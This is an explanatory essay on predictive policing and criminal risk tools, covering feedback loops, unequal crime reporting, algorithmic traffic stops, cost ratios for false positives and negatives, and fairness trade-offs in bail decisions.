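In 2013, the Chicago Police Department began using its Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their estimated risk of involvement in gun violence without separating likely victims from likely shooters. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated an early version, comparing the 426 people on it with similar people who were not. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and the researchers suspected that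 some had used the list to find suspects after shootings. The department abandoned the list in 2019.

If that suspicion is right, even a correct flag could harm the person flagged. A man at high risk of being shot would have received closer scrutiny from detectives but no measurable protection.

In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2024) forecast only who would be shot. They trained a model on arrest and victimisation records for almost 644,000 people and tested it on data not used in training. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 17% were shot within 18 months, which they report is 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. The predicted victims had almost the same demographic make-up as the actual victims, so the model did not seem to exaggerate the risk for groups that have more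 contact with police.

Even with this accuracy, about 415 of the 500 people were false positives. Sending police after all 500 would put them under suspicion for being in danger of being shot, when most of them would not have been shot. Offering them all help seems far more reasonable. Heller and colleagues calculated that it would be worth spending up to $190,900 per person on a programme that halved the risk, which implies a value of more than $2 million for each shooting prevented. They argue that there are legal, ethical and practical barriers to using the predictions for law enforcement.

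There are many more false negatives than false positives. If 17% is 106 times the average rate, the average is about 0.16%, or roughly 4,300 people shot over 18 months in a city of 2.7 million. A programme for the top 500 would reach about 85 of them, or 2%. If the help works, this is a reason to expand the programme and accept more false positives. Expanding it would be a poor response if being flagged led to a police search.

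A programme described as help can still harm the people it selects. A caseworker's visit can expose someone to gossip or retaliation, and a police department that holds a list of likely victims can later use it to look for suspects. A false positive does little harm only if the department keeps its offers of help separate from its search for suspects.

### How patrols produce the records that justify more patrols

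Patrols can also make an unfounded forecast look correct. Drug possession rarely has a victim who calls the police, so it mostly enters the records when an officer finds it. If officers search harder in one neighbourhood, its records will show more drug crime even if drug use is the same everywhere.

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied the published algorithm of PredPol, then a leading American vendor, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared the results with an estimate, based on public health data, of where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers repeatedly to poorer neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. In *Societal Consequences of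 Biased Data in Predictive Policing* (2017), Lum attributes such results to incomplete police records that over-represent some groups.

A small example shows why new data may not correct the problem. Two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding an offence in either. Because of past policing, North starts with 60 recorded offences and South with 40. The department sends out 100 patrols a week for ten weeks, and on average they find 100 offences in total.

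| Where patrols go | Records in North | Records in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ten weeks | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Equally to both districts | 110 | 90 | 55% |
| In proportion to past records | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All to the district with more records | 160 | 40 | 80% |

Sending patrols in proportion to past records preserves the original imbalance indefinitely, even though North and South have the same amount of crime. Sending every patrol to the district with more records makes North appear to have four times as much crime as South. Under the proportional rule, an analyst who also knew the number of patrols could detect the mistake, because officers found 60 offences on 600 patrols in North and 40 on 400 in South, a rate of 10% in both. Under the second rule, nobody patrols South, so the analyst cannot compare the rates.

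In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) prove that small real differences in crime can have the same effect. In their model, an officer visits one of two districts each day, chosen at random with probability proportional to the crimes already recorded there. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district eventually receives practically all the visits, although its share of the crime would justify only 52%.

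Reports from residents greatly weaken the loop, because they reach the police wherever the officer is. If reports are accurate and count as much as the officer's own discoveries, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives the second district 53.6% of the visits, close to the correct 52.4%. With crime rates of 10% and 20%, the second district would get 73% of the visits, compared with a correct share of 67%. The loop is therefore a severe problem for offences that only patrols uncover and a more modest one for offences such as burglary, provided that victims report them at similar rates everywhere.

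In response to the Oakland simulation, PredPol said that it did not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations to make its forecasts, and the company behind HunchLab, another tool, said that its crime data came from victims' reports. These replies limit what the simulation can establish about those products. But they are no defence for a department that puts drug arrests into a similar model, and they leave open whether victims' reports are reliable.

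Deterrence also works against the loop. If patrols prevent more crimes than they uncover, a patrolled neighbourhood will have fewer records, and the tool will start sending officers elsewhere. It might do so too soon, since the neighbourhood may be quiet only because the officers are there.

### Who bears the errors

The best-known field test of racial bias took place in Los Angeles. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) analysed a randomised trial in which officers received hot spots chosen by an algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Akpinar and colleagues report that officers made more arrests in the places the algorithm chose, but about the same number or fewer after adjustment for those places' crime rates. They also describe the researchers who analysed the trial as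 affiliated with PredPol.

The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more racially unequal than the analysts' choices had. But the algorithm and the analysts could both have sent too many officers to the same neighbourhoods. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, object that the trial did not measure where patrols became concentrated after long use, when a feedback loop would matter most. Arrest counts also leave out most of the burden of a false positive, such as a stop or search that finds nothing.

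Semsar and colleagues tried to measure that concentration in a simulation of Baltimore based on real crime records. They moved 40 or 400 simulated officers around the city for 300 days. Each day, the crimes that officers detected were added to the data for the next day's forecast. PredPol's method detected more crime than two simpler hot-spot methods in seven of eight scenarios. In six of the eight, it also produced the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. But its bias grew faster, so the ranking might change over a longer period. In some scenarios, the extra officers went to white neighbourhoods.

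These results suggest that an algorithm will not necessarily send too many officers to Black neighbourhoods, and that dropping it would not necessarily remove the problem, because the older hot-spot methods had feedback loops too. But the simulation counts a detected crime as a success and does not model deterrence, so it cannot show which method would leave residents safer.

In *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), the American news organisation The Markup analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had issued for 38 jurisdictions. The software tended to make more predictions for neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents and lower incomes, while some whiter and wealthier neighbourhoods had few or none. The reporters could not determine how many predictions were wrong, because nobody had a full record of the crimes.

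In 2023, The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021) had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a percent. Deterrence is unlikely to explain the low rate, because the police said they had rarely used the predictions. Crime on a particular block during a particular shift is rare, so even a useful tool would usually be wrong, and the fairest test is how much more often it is right than a random choice of block. Still, if Plainfield had sent a patrol to every flagged block, nearly all the patrols would have gone to places with no reported crime of the predicted type.

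Unequal reporting by victims can produce errors even without a feedback loop. Akpinar and colleagues built a simulation from a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Across districts, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of crime in half a year, and 13% to 33% of victims had told the police. They generated crimes to match these rates, deleted the unreported ones, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model flagged the 50 cells with the highest predicted crime, about 6% of the city.

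| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported | Predicted hot spots as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 20% |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 126% |

Usaquén had the highest rate of victimisation in the city and received about a fifth of the hot spots that its crime justified. Kennedy received about a quarter too many. In another low-reporting district, Rafael Uribe Uribe, a cell needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it.

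The researchers then divided each district's predictions by its reporting rate. This brought the number of predicted hot spots in most districts closer to the true number, but the model still often chose the wrong cells within a district. Correcting that would require separate surveys of hundreds of small areas. A newer method flags areas whose records differ from those of similar places, but *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) cautions that such a difference is not an estimate of how much crime is missing from the records.

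Black neighbourhoods in the United States may not always resemble Usaquén. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in which victims reported 44% of assaults by one Black person on another, compared with 25 to 33% for other racial combinations. If that pattern holds in a city, a model trained on victims' reports could send too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods because their residents report a larger share of assaults.

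### Over-policing and under-protection

Randall Kennedy, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Race, Crime, and the Law* (1997) that Black Americans have suffered more from too little enforcement of the criminal law than from too much. On this view, failing to flag a high-crime place is a worse error than flagging a safe one, because the residents left exposed are often poor and cannot buy other protection. In a related argument for forecasting, the R Street Institute says that crime is concentrated in a few places and among a small share of people, so data can help police put scarce officers where they will prevent the most harm.

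Under-protection is also easy to overlook in the data. In Usaquén, 87% of victims never told the police, so most crimes in unflagged cells would not appear in an evaluation as false negatives. A department could leave a district almost without patrols and still find few recorded errors there. In bail decisions, by contrast, the hidden errors are wrongful detentions.

Events in Baltimore offer some support for Kennedy's concern. Freddie Gray, a 25-year-old Black man, died in 2015 from injuries he suffered in police custody. During the protests that followed, police pulled back for about a month, and killings and shootings rose. But looters also took large quantities of drugs from about 30 pharmacies and clinics, so the pullback may explain only part of the rise.

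Others argue that more police do not necessarily bring more protection. Semsar and colleagues cite Michelle Alexander, who wrote *The New Jim Crow*. She argues that police presence often reassures white neighbourhoods but causes fear and instability in Black ones, where young people have called it "The Occupation". The ACLU of Colorado (2025), a civil liberties group, warns that tools trained on discriminatory stops and arrests will send police back to the same communities. A minor conviction resulting from one of those visits can later raise a person's bail score.

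Kennedy's side can reply that the danger comes from what officers do when they arrive, and that police can patrol a place without arresting many people. In Pittsburgh, officers made only four arrests on 20,000 hot-spot patrols. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports that the models there used selected crime records and emergency calls, and left out arrests, drug offences and race. The patrols may still have done harm, because arrest counts leave out stops and the discomfort of being watched. But if patrols can cut serious violence by a quarter or more with so few arrests, failing to patrol a violent block seems the worse mistake.

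The case for accepting extra stops would be much weaker in Shreveport, where the trial found no evidence of reduced crime. The protesters in Baltimore complained of heavy surveillance, wrongful arrests, and slow and inadequate responses when residents called for help. A neighbourhood can suffer both errors at once, and sending more patrols to make stops would not make officers answer those calls.

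### Vehicle stops prompted by algorithms

American agencies now also use algorithms to flag drivers. Automated licence plate readers photograph passing vehicles and record the time and place. Police have long used them to find stolen cars by matching plates to a list. Newer systems flag travel patterns that seem suspicious, even when nobody has reported the vehicle or its driver.

*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) revealed a nationwide programme of this kind. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Federal agents may then ask local police to stop the driver, and the police typically give speeding or failure to signal as the reason. Driving on back roads, renting a car or making a short trip to the border region can attract suspicion.

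A false positive here can lead to an arrest and large legal bills. In 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who was delivering packages for a small trucking company, at the Border Patrol's request. They found no contraband but arrested him because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his supervisor said had come from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges, and his employer estimated that the case had cost $20,000 in legal fees. A false negative lets a smuggler through, and the harm depends on whether the vehicle holds a small amount of cannabis or people whom traffickers are holding captive.

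Estimates of how often the flags are right differ widely. A former Border Patrol agent told Tau and Burke that his searches found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for, while an official in another sector knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone. Federal agents flagged Alek Schott, a Houston man, for an overnight business trip. A Texas deputy who searched his car and found nothing remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

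A low success rate would be expected, because most drivers are harmless. Suppose a system monitors a million drivers, 100 of whom are smuggling. It flags 90 of the smugglers and, with a false positive rate of just 1%, almost 10,000 of the other drivers. More than 99% of the flagged drivers would therefore be harmless, and an officer who read a flag as strong evidence of guilt would be badly mistaken.

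The practice appears to be spreading. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns Suspicious* (Stanley, 2026) collects cases from several states and describes tools from Flock Safety, a major supplier of plate readers, that can search travel records alongside arrest files and data bought from brokers. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) reports that teams at the Department of Homeland Security have flagged people for stops because of their financial activity. *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software* (Firstenberg, 2026) reports that many police agencies in the San Francisco Bay Area are also buying software from Peregrine that critics fear will increase racial profiling.

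Schott sued, and in September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable for the stop. Putman (2026), in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, explains that the verdict centred on evidence that Schott had not committed the stated traffic violation and that a county policy or custom led to the stop. The jury did not have to decide how accurate the flag was.

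These errors are hard to count because officers often conceal the real reason for the stop. An innocent driver may leave with a warning about a lane change and never learn that an algorithm had flagged them. Stanley and Laperruque learned of such cases mainly through court proceedings or because an officer chose to explain. Without a record of every flag and what the search found, nobody outside the agencies can calculate how often the flags are wrong, or whether the errors affect one group of drivers more than others.

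## Setting the relative cost of false positives and false negatives

Once officials have judged how bad each error is, they can turn the judgment into a threshold. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, C_FN the cost of a false negative, and p a person's risk. Flagging the person has a 1 − p chance of being a mistake, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the person unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

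(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and then dividing by C_FP + C_FN gives the rule:

flag when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Doubling both costs doesn't change the threshold, so officials only need to decide how bad one error is relative to the other. The rule works only if the scores are accurate. If a tool overstates everyone's risk, a threshold set by this rule will flag too many people.

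Corbett-Davies and colleagues value a bail policy at the number of violent crimes it prevents, minus c for each person it detains, where c is the cost of one detention measured in crimes prevented. Detaining someone with risk p is then worth p − c, so a court should detain everyone whose risk is above c.

The two forms are equivalent, but it is easy to make a mistake when converting between them. Suppose an official thinks that jailing someone does half as much harm as a violent crime. In the second form, c is 0.5 and the threshold is 50%. If the official instead uses the first form and enters a false positive as half as bad as a false negative, the threshold is 33%. The thresholds differ because c applies to every detention, including those of people who would have offended. Releasing such a person allows a crime, which costs 1, but avoids a detention, which saves c. The net cost of a false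 negative is therefore 1 − c, or 0.5, the same as the cost of a false positive. An official who thinks that jail also harms people who would have offended should use the 50% threshold.

### What the cost ratio does to the gap

Applying the rule to groups A and B gives very different error rates at different cost ratios, even though both groups always face the same threshold.

| Judgment about costs | Threshold | Risk levels flagged | False positive rate, A and B | False negative rate, A and B | Total errors |
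|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative ten times as bad | 9% | All | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 1,120 |
| False negative three times as bad | 25% | 30%, 60%, 80% | 80.0% and 46.3% | 1.8% and 12.1% | 720 |
| Equally bad | 50% | 60%, 80% | 48.9% and 14.9% | 12.7% and 39.4% | 520 |
| False positive twice as bad | 67% | 80% | 13.3% and 3.0% | 56.4% and 75.8% | 640 |
| False positive ten times as bad | 91% | None | 0% and 0% | 100% and 100% | 880 |

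The gap in false positive rates is 34 points when the two errors are equally bad, and falls to about 10 points when a false positive is twice as bad as a false negative. When either error is ten times as bad as the other, the gap disappears because the court treats everybody the same way.

Officials should therefore settle the cost ratio before they adjust anything for fairness. Suppose a county uses the 50% threshold by habit, dislikes the 34-point gap, and sets different thresholds for the two groups. If its officials believe that a wrongful detention is twice as bad as a missed offender, a single threshold of 67% would have removed most of the gap. It would also have reduced the total cost from 840 to 720, counting each false positive as two.

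The ratio does not have to be exact. In this example, the court flags the same 400 people if it treats a false positive as anywhere between 1.5 and 4 times as bad as a false negative, so officials don't need to settle whether the right number is two or three. With finer scores, the flagged group would change at more ratios, but many courts use only a few risk levels.

### Recovering the ratio from an existing tool

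Many tools have no stated cost ratio, but anyone who knows a tool's threshold can calculate the implied ratio. A threshold of t implies that a false positive is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a false negative. A court that detains everyone whose predicted risk is above 20% is acting as if a wrongful detention were a quarter as bad as releasing someone who goes on to offend.

If the threshold is unknown, analysts sometimes use error counts instead. They assume that a tool that makes three false positives for every false negative weights a false negative three times as heavily as a false positive. This method is unreliable because, as with COMPAS, the counts also depend on how risk is distributed. For the equal-cost policy in the example, it would give a ratio of 1.6 overall, 3.1 within group A and 0.8 within group B.

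The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) is a good example because its users chose their cost ratios deliberately. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, developed it with the University of Cambridge to help custody officers decide what to do with people under arrest. Each of HART's 509 decision trees votes for one of three forecasts for the next two years. High risk means a serious offence such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence, moderate risk means only a lesser offence, and low risk means no offence. The force thought the worst error was to rate someone low risk who then committed a serious offence, so the builders gave that error the most weight.

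Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested the model on 14,882 custody cases from 2013 that its builders had not used. The table gives each result as a share of all cases.

| HART's forecast | Serious offence | Lesser offence only | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Moderate | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% |
| Low | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% |

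Urwin uses "cautious error" for a risk forecast that was too high and "dangerous error" for one that was too low. She concludes that HART became more cautious in 2013, when serious offending was more common than in most of the years used to build it. But that conclusion depends on which errors one compares.

| Errors compared | Ratio when built | Ratio in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All cautious errors to all dangerous errors | 1.94 | 2.26 |
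| People wrongly rated high to serious offenders not rated high | 2.80 | 2.18 |
| People rated high who committed no offence to people rated low who committed a serious one | 2.19 | 3.07 |

Two of the ratios rose and one fell, although the model and its cost settings stayed the same. The people coming into custody had changed, and the model predicted their behaviour less well. A better way to recover HART's ratio would be to look at people who only just received a high rating, such as a man in Urwin's case studies who got 248 votes for high and 242 for moderate. If a quarter of such people went on to commit a serious offence, the effective threshold would be about 25%, and HART would be treating a missed serious offender as three times as bad as an unnecessary high rating.

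The force's preferred summary of HART is also generous. University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* describes the model as 98% accurate at avoiding the most dangerous error. In the 2013 data, about 98% of the people HART rated low committed no serious offence. But 88% of everyone in custody committed no serious offence, so rating everyone low would have scored 88%. HART gave a high rating to only 53% of those who did commit a serious offence. Most of the rest were rated moderate, so the 98% figure does not count them.

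Adding up all the cautious errors hides differences in how they affected people. Durham's Checkpoint programme offered some suspects an alternative to prosecution. According to *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), HART was meant to identify moderate-risk suspects as eligible. Someone wrongly rated high could lose that chance, while someone wrongly rated moderate instead of low could gain it. The dangerous errors varied too, because HART counted arrests whether or not they led to a conviction. Urwin examined three cases in which people rated low were later arrested for a serious offence. Police took no further action in two of them, and a court acquitted the suspect in the third.

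### The costs at which a recommendation is justified

Researchers can also leave the cost ratio open and ask which ratios would justify a tool's recommendations. Two overlapping teams did this for the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges deciding on bail. It uses age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction turns the scores into recommendations using its own framework. That framework reflects local values, so each jurisdiction in effect sets its own cost ratio.

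In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff showed the judge the risk assessment only when the case number was even, which in effect created a randomised trial. The assessment recommended either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. A false positive in this trial meant demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. Some of these people paid and went home, so the average false positive did less harm than a wrongful detention.

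In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases and estimated that, whatever the judge decided, 67% of people would have attended court and 20% would have missed a date. Cash bail could make a difference only for the other 13%. Demanding high bail from 100 typical defendants would therefore stop 13 of them from missing a date and be needless for 67. It would be worthwhile only if preventing one missed date outweighed about five needless demands. More than 90% would have committed no new violent offence in any case, so preventing one such offence would have to outweigh more than nine needless demands.

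The full analysis, which accounts for each person's characteristics, leads to a similar conclusion. Release without cash was the better decision for a large majority of people unless a bad outcome was much worse than a needlessly harsh decision. Cash bail was the right choice only slightly more often when the tool had recommended it, which suggests that the recommendation added little information.

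These estimates assume that the researchers could account for everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoid that assumption. When a judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done without it. They therefore calculate the best and worst the tool could have done in such cases, and favour the judge or the tool only if the same one does better across the whole range.

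With the cost of a false negative set at 1, the judge's unaided decisions were better than the tool's recommendations when the cost of a false positive was at least 1.63 for missed court dates, or at least 0.35 for violent crime. The tool's recommendations were not better than the judge's unaided decisions at any false-positive cost between 0.01 and 100.

The result for violent crime holds only if a missed violent crime is at most about three times as bad as needless bail, which corresponds to a false positive cost of 0.35. Many people would put the ratio much higher, and in that range the data cannot establish whether the judge or the tool was better. In the study, the tool would have demanded cash unnecessarily more often than the judge did, especially from non-white defendants, which is a reason for caution about following it automatically. Showing the judge the tool's recommendation did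 not significantly change the number of errors.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, with 9,855 cases in Utah, where the same assessment looked lenient compared with judges. In 53% of the cases in which judges did not see the assessment, they demanded cash although it recommended release. In only 5% did they release the defendant when it recommended cash. In Dane County, judges had more often been more lenient than the assessment. The Public Safety Assessment therefore has no single cost ratio, and a county cannot assume that adopting it will make bail decisions harsher or milder.

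The Utah paper also questions the threshold rule. A risk score estimates what someone will do if released, but a judge needs to know how much bail would reduce the risk. Suppose bail would cut one defendant's risk of a new crime from 60% to 45%, and another's from 30% to 5%. If demanding bail does a fifth as much harm as a crime, it is justified only when it cuts the risk by more than 20 percentage points, so only the second defendant should face it. The simple threshold would require bail from both, because both risks are above 20%. That threshold works for detention to the extent that jail prevents nearly all the crimes, but it works much less well for milder measures.

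### Should every group have the same ratio?

In Philadelphia, Richard Berk gave missed murders ten times the weight of false alarms. He wants the ratio of these weights to be the same for every group. In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, Berk and Kuchibhotla (2021) call this cost ratio parity and list it as one of several kinds of fairness.

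If the demand applies to the costs used in the decision, it leads to a single threshold for everyone. If it applies to error counts, which is how Berk and others measured the ratio in earlier work, it leads to different treatment of people with the same risk. To bring group A's figure of 3.1 down to group B's 0.8, the court would have to release about 193 of the 400 people in group A with a 60% risk while detaining everyone in group B with that risk. The first version is more sensible because the second applies different costs to the two groups to make their counts look alike.

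Even that version is open to objection, because detention may harm one group more than another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume the same cost for everyone mainly because individual costs are hard to estimate, and they say relaxing the assumption would hardly change their formal results. The earlier example based on Huq's argument implies thresholds of 65% for group A and 50% for group B. On this view, using one ratio for both groups would ignore some of the harm to group A.

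But the argument also works in the other direction. A homeless man without a job or children may lose less from a month in jail than an employed father, so a court that counted all the consequences would detain him at a lower level of predicted risk. Most people would find that unfair, even if the court estimated the losses correctly. A court could avoid this by giving everyone's liberty the same weight and adding only the harm to third parties, such as children. The homeless man would still face a lower threshold than the father, but only because fewer people depended on him.

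Harm to children also varies a great deal within each group. A court that knows a defendant is a single parent can take that into account, whatever the defendant's race, instead of relying on a group average. This would still benefit a group in which more defendants have dependants. But it would miss damage to a neighbourhood where many residents are already in jail, which is the part of Huq's argument that most clearly supports different ratios. Without good measurements of that damage, the same ratio for everyone seems the better default.

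### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to judge a tool by its overall accuracy, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* reports a later comparison in which HART was right 53.8% of the time and custody officers 52.2%. That difference is small, but the force had built HART to accept more mistakes overall in order to avoid one kind. The difference was much larger for low-risk forecasts, where HART was right 78.8% of the time and the officers 66.5%.

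Berk and Kuchibhotla point out that if no one chooses a ratio, an algorithm will still have one, and it may be far from what anyone wants. Ben-Michael and colleagues used Llama 3, a language model, to decide the Dane County cases from the same facts the assessment uses. Their instructions mentioned the risks on both sides but did not specify how to weigh them. The model's decisions required unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge's did.

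Officials can also choose the ratio after seeing the results. Someone who wanted to eliminate the gap between groups A and B could declare one error ten times as bad as the other because that ratio removes the gap. The ratio would then no longer describe how bad the errors are. Some revision is reasonable, though. A judge who starts with Blackstone's ten to one may decide it was wrong after finding that it implies releasing people with an 80% risk of violence. Officials who change the ratio because of the gap should openly give that as their reason.

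One safeguard is to write down the cost ratio and the reasons for it before testing the tool. Oswald and colleagues propose that police forces use a checklist to justify any precautionary approach to false negatives, as well as the percentage of each error. Another safeguard is to report results for a range of ratios, as the Dane County researchers did. Millard (2025) compares several methods for doing this, including decision curves and cost curves, which show how well a classifier performs as the threshold or costs change.

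A single ratio also works badly when the predicted outcome covers crimes that differ greatly in seriousness. Suppose a detention does 50 units of harm, a shoplifting offence 20 and a serious assault 500. One defendant has a 60% risk of shoplifting and no risk of violence, so the expected harm from releasing him is 12. Another has a 20% risk of committing a serious assault, so the expected harm is 100. A tool that predicts any new arrest, with a threshold of 50%, would detain the first defendant and release the second. The remedy is to estimate the risk of each type of crime separately, multiply each risk by the harm of that crime, and detain only if the total is greater than the harm of detention.

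## Measuring how much overall error a smaller gap costs

Once officials have set a cost ratio, a single threshold gives the lowest total cost of errors that the scores allow. Officials can narrow the gap between groups at that threshold only by accepting a higher total cost. The trade-off curve shows, for each size of the gap, the lowest overall error that any rule using the same scores can achieve.

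In the invented groups A and B, the 50% threshold produces 520 errors and a gap of 34 percentage points between the two groups' false positive rates. A court could narrow that gap by flagging fewer people in group A or more people in group B.

| Policy | People flagged | Total errors | False positive rate, A and B | False negative rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% threshold for both groups | 1,000 | 520 | 48.9% and 14.9% | 12.7% and 39.4% |
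| Group A's threshold raised to 70% | 600 | 600 | 13.3% and 14.9% | 56.4% and 39.4% |
| Group B's threshold lowered to 20% | 1,300 | 640 | 48.9% and 46.3% | 12.7% and 12.1% |

Raising group A's threshold to 70% releases the group's 400 people with a 60% risk. This adds 80 errors and closes about 32 points of the false positive gap, or roughly 2.5 extra errors per point. But the court now releases more than half the offenders in group A, so the gap in false negative rates reverses.

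Lowering group B's threshold to 20% makes both kinds of error rate nearly equal across the two groups. It adds 120 errors, or about 3.8 for each percentage point it takes off the false positive gap. The court flags 300 more people in group B, 210 of whom would not have offended, and it still flags the same people in group A who would not have offended.

These exchange rates depend on the relative weight given to each type of error. Suppose a missed offender counts as twice as bad as a wrongful flag. The 50% threshold is still the best single policy, with a weighted error total of 720. Closing the gap by raising group A's threshold would increase the total to 1,040, while closing it by lowering group B's threshold, which flags more people in that group, would increase it only to 750.

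If a flag means detention, one of the two changes also frees 400 jail places, while the other needs 300 more. A county that wanted to keep detaining 1,000 people could release about 176 people in group A who have a 60% risk and detain the same number in group B who have a 30% risk. Both false positive rates would then be about 33%, and total errors would be 625. The number of offenders left free would rise from 200 to 253.

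### Tracing the curve

An analyst can trace the curve by keeping the model fixed and trying every pair of thresholds, one for each group. For each pair, she records the total errors and the gaps in both error rates, then keeps the pair with the fewest errors at each size of gap. Matsui Smola and Smola describe a version that allows lotteries, in which a court flags a random share of the people with a given score. Each group's error rates are then weighted averages of its rates at the separate thresholds, so linear programming can find the best mixture of thresholds.

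In the example, releasing a random 382 of the 400 people in group A with a 60% risk would make the false positive rates exactly equal, with 596 errors overall. This adds 2.25 errors for each percentage point it takes off the gap. The earlier figure was slightly higher because a 70% threshold releases 18 more people than necessary.

The gap in false negative rates has its own trade-off with overall error. Releasing only 244 of those 400 people would equalise the false negative rates with 569 errors, but leave a gap of 12 points in false positive rates. Releasing any more would open a false negative gap in the other direction. An analyst who records only one gap will miss changes in the other.

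The curve is normally convex, so each further equal reduction in the gap adds at least as much error as the one before. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove this for several kinds of gap, including the gap in false positive rates. The curve has this shape because a court can begin by releasing the people closest to the threshold. Releasing someone with a 51% risk adds only 0.04 expected errors for each false positive avoided. At a risk of 60% the figure is 0.5, and at 80% it is 3. The curve in the example is straight only because everyone the court releases has the same risk.

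With real data, the analyst should choose the thresholds on one set of people and count the errors on another, because a rule usually performs better on the data used to choose it. She should also repeat both steps on resampled data to get confidence intervals for the errors and both gaps.

### Why the best rule uses different thresholds

The calculations above assume that the court adjusts its thresholds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that no other kind of rule does better among those with equal false positive rates, provided risk varies continuously within each group. The best such rule detains everybody above a threshold that can differ by group. As before, they value a rule by the crimes it prevents, minus the cost of its detentions.

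The proof starts with any rule that has equal false positive rates but doesn't use thresholds. Such a rule must detain some people while releasing riskier people from the same group. Suppose it detains 10 people with a 30% risk, of whom 7 are harmless, and releases 35 people with an 80% risk, of whom 7 are harmless. Releasing the 10 and detaining the 35 leaves the number of harmless people in jail unchanged, so the false positive rates stay equal. The court detains 25 more people and prevents 25 more crimes. In this model a detention is less harmful than a crime, so the swap is an improvement. The same argument works when officials only require the gap between the rates to stay below some limit.

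To equalize false positive rates, a court therefore generally has to treat people with the same risk differently based on their group, which may be unlawful when the groups are defined by race.

Zeng and colleagues give formulas for the thresholds when both errors count equally:

threshold for group A = (q_A + t) / (2q_A + t)

threshold for group B = (q_B − t) / (2q_B − t)

Here q_A is the share of the whole population who are harmless members of group A, and q_B is the same for group B. The slope of the trade-off curve is t, the increase in the overall error rate per unit of gap closed. In the example, q_A is 450 out of 2,000, or 0.225, and q_B is 0.335. Closing the gap by one percentage point adds 2.25 errors among 2,000 people, so t is 0.1125. The formulas then give thresholds of 60% for group A and 40% for group B. The best rule therefore moves both thresholds, but only decisions in group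 A change, because nobody in group B has a risk between 40% and 50%. The court also needs the lottery because many people in group A have a score right at the 60% threshold.

### The cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured this tradeoff using ProPublica's data on 3,377 defendants. Each had either been arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent two years free without such an arrest. They trained their risk model and chose thresholds on a random 70% of the defendants, tested them on the other 30%, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

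Every rule detained 30% of defendants. The single threshold detained 40% of all Black defendants and 18% of all white defendants, and gave the false positive rates of 32% and 14% mentioned earlier. The researchers then imposed three fairness requirements, one at a time.

| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom the single threshold would have released |
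|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with a similar number of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

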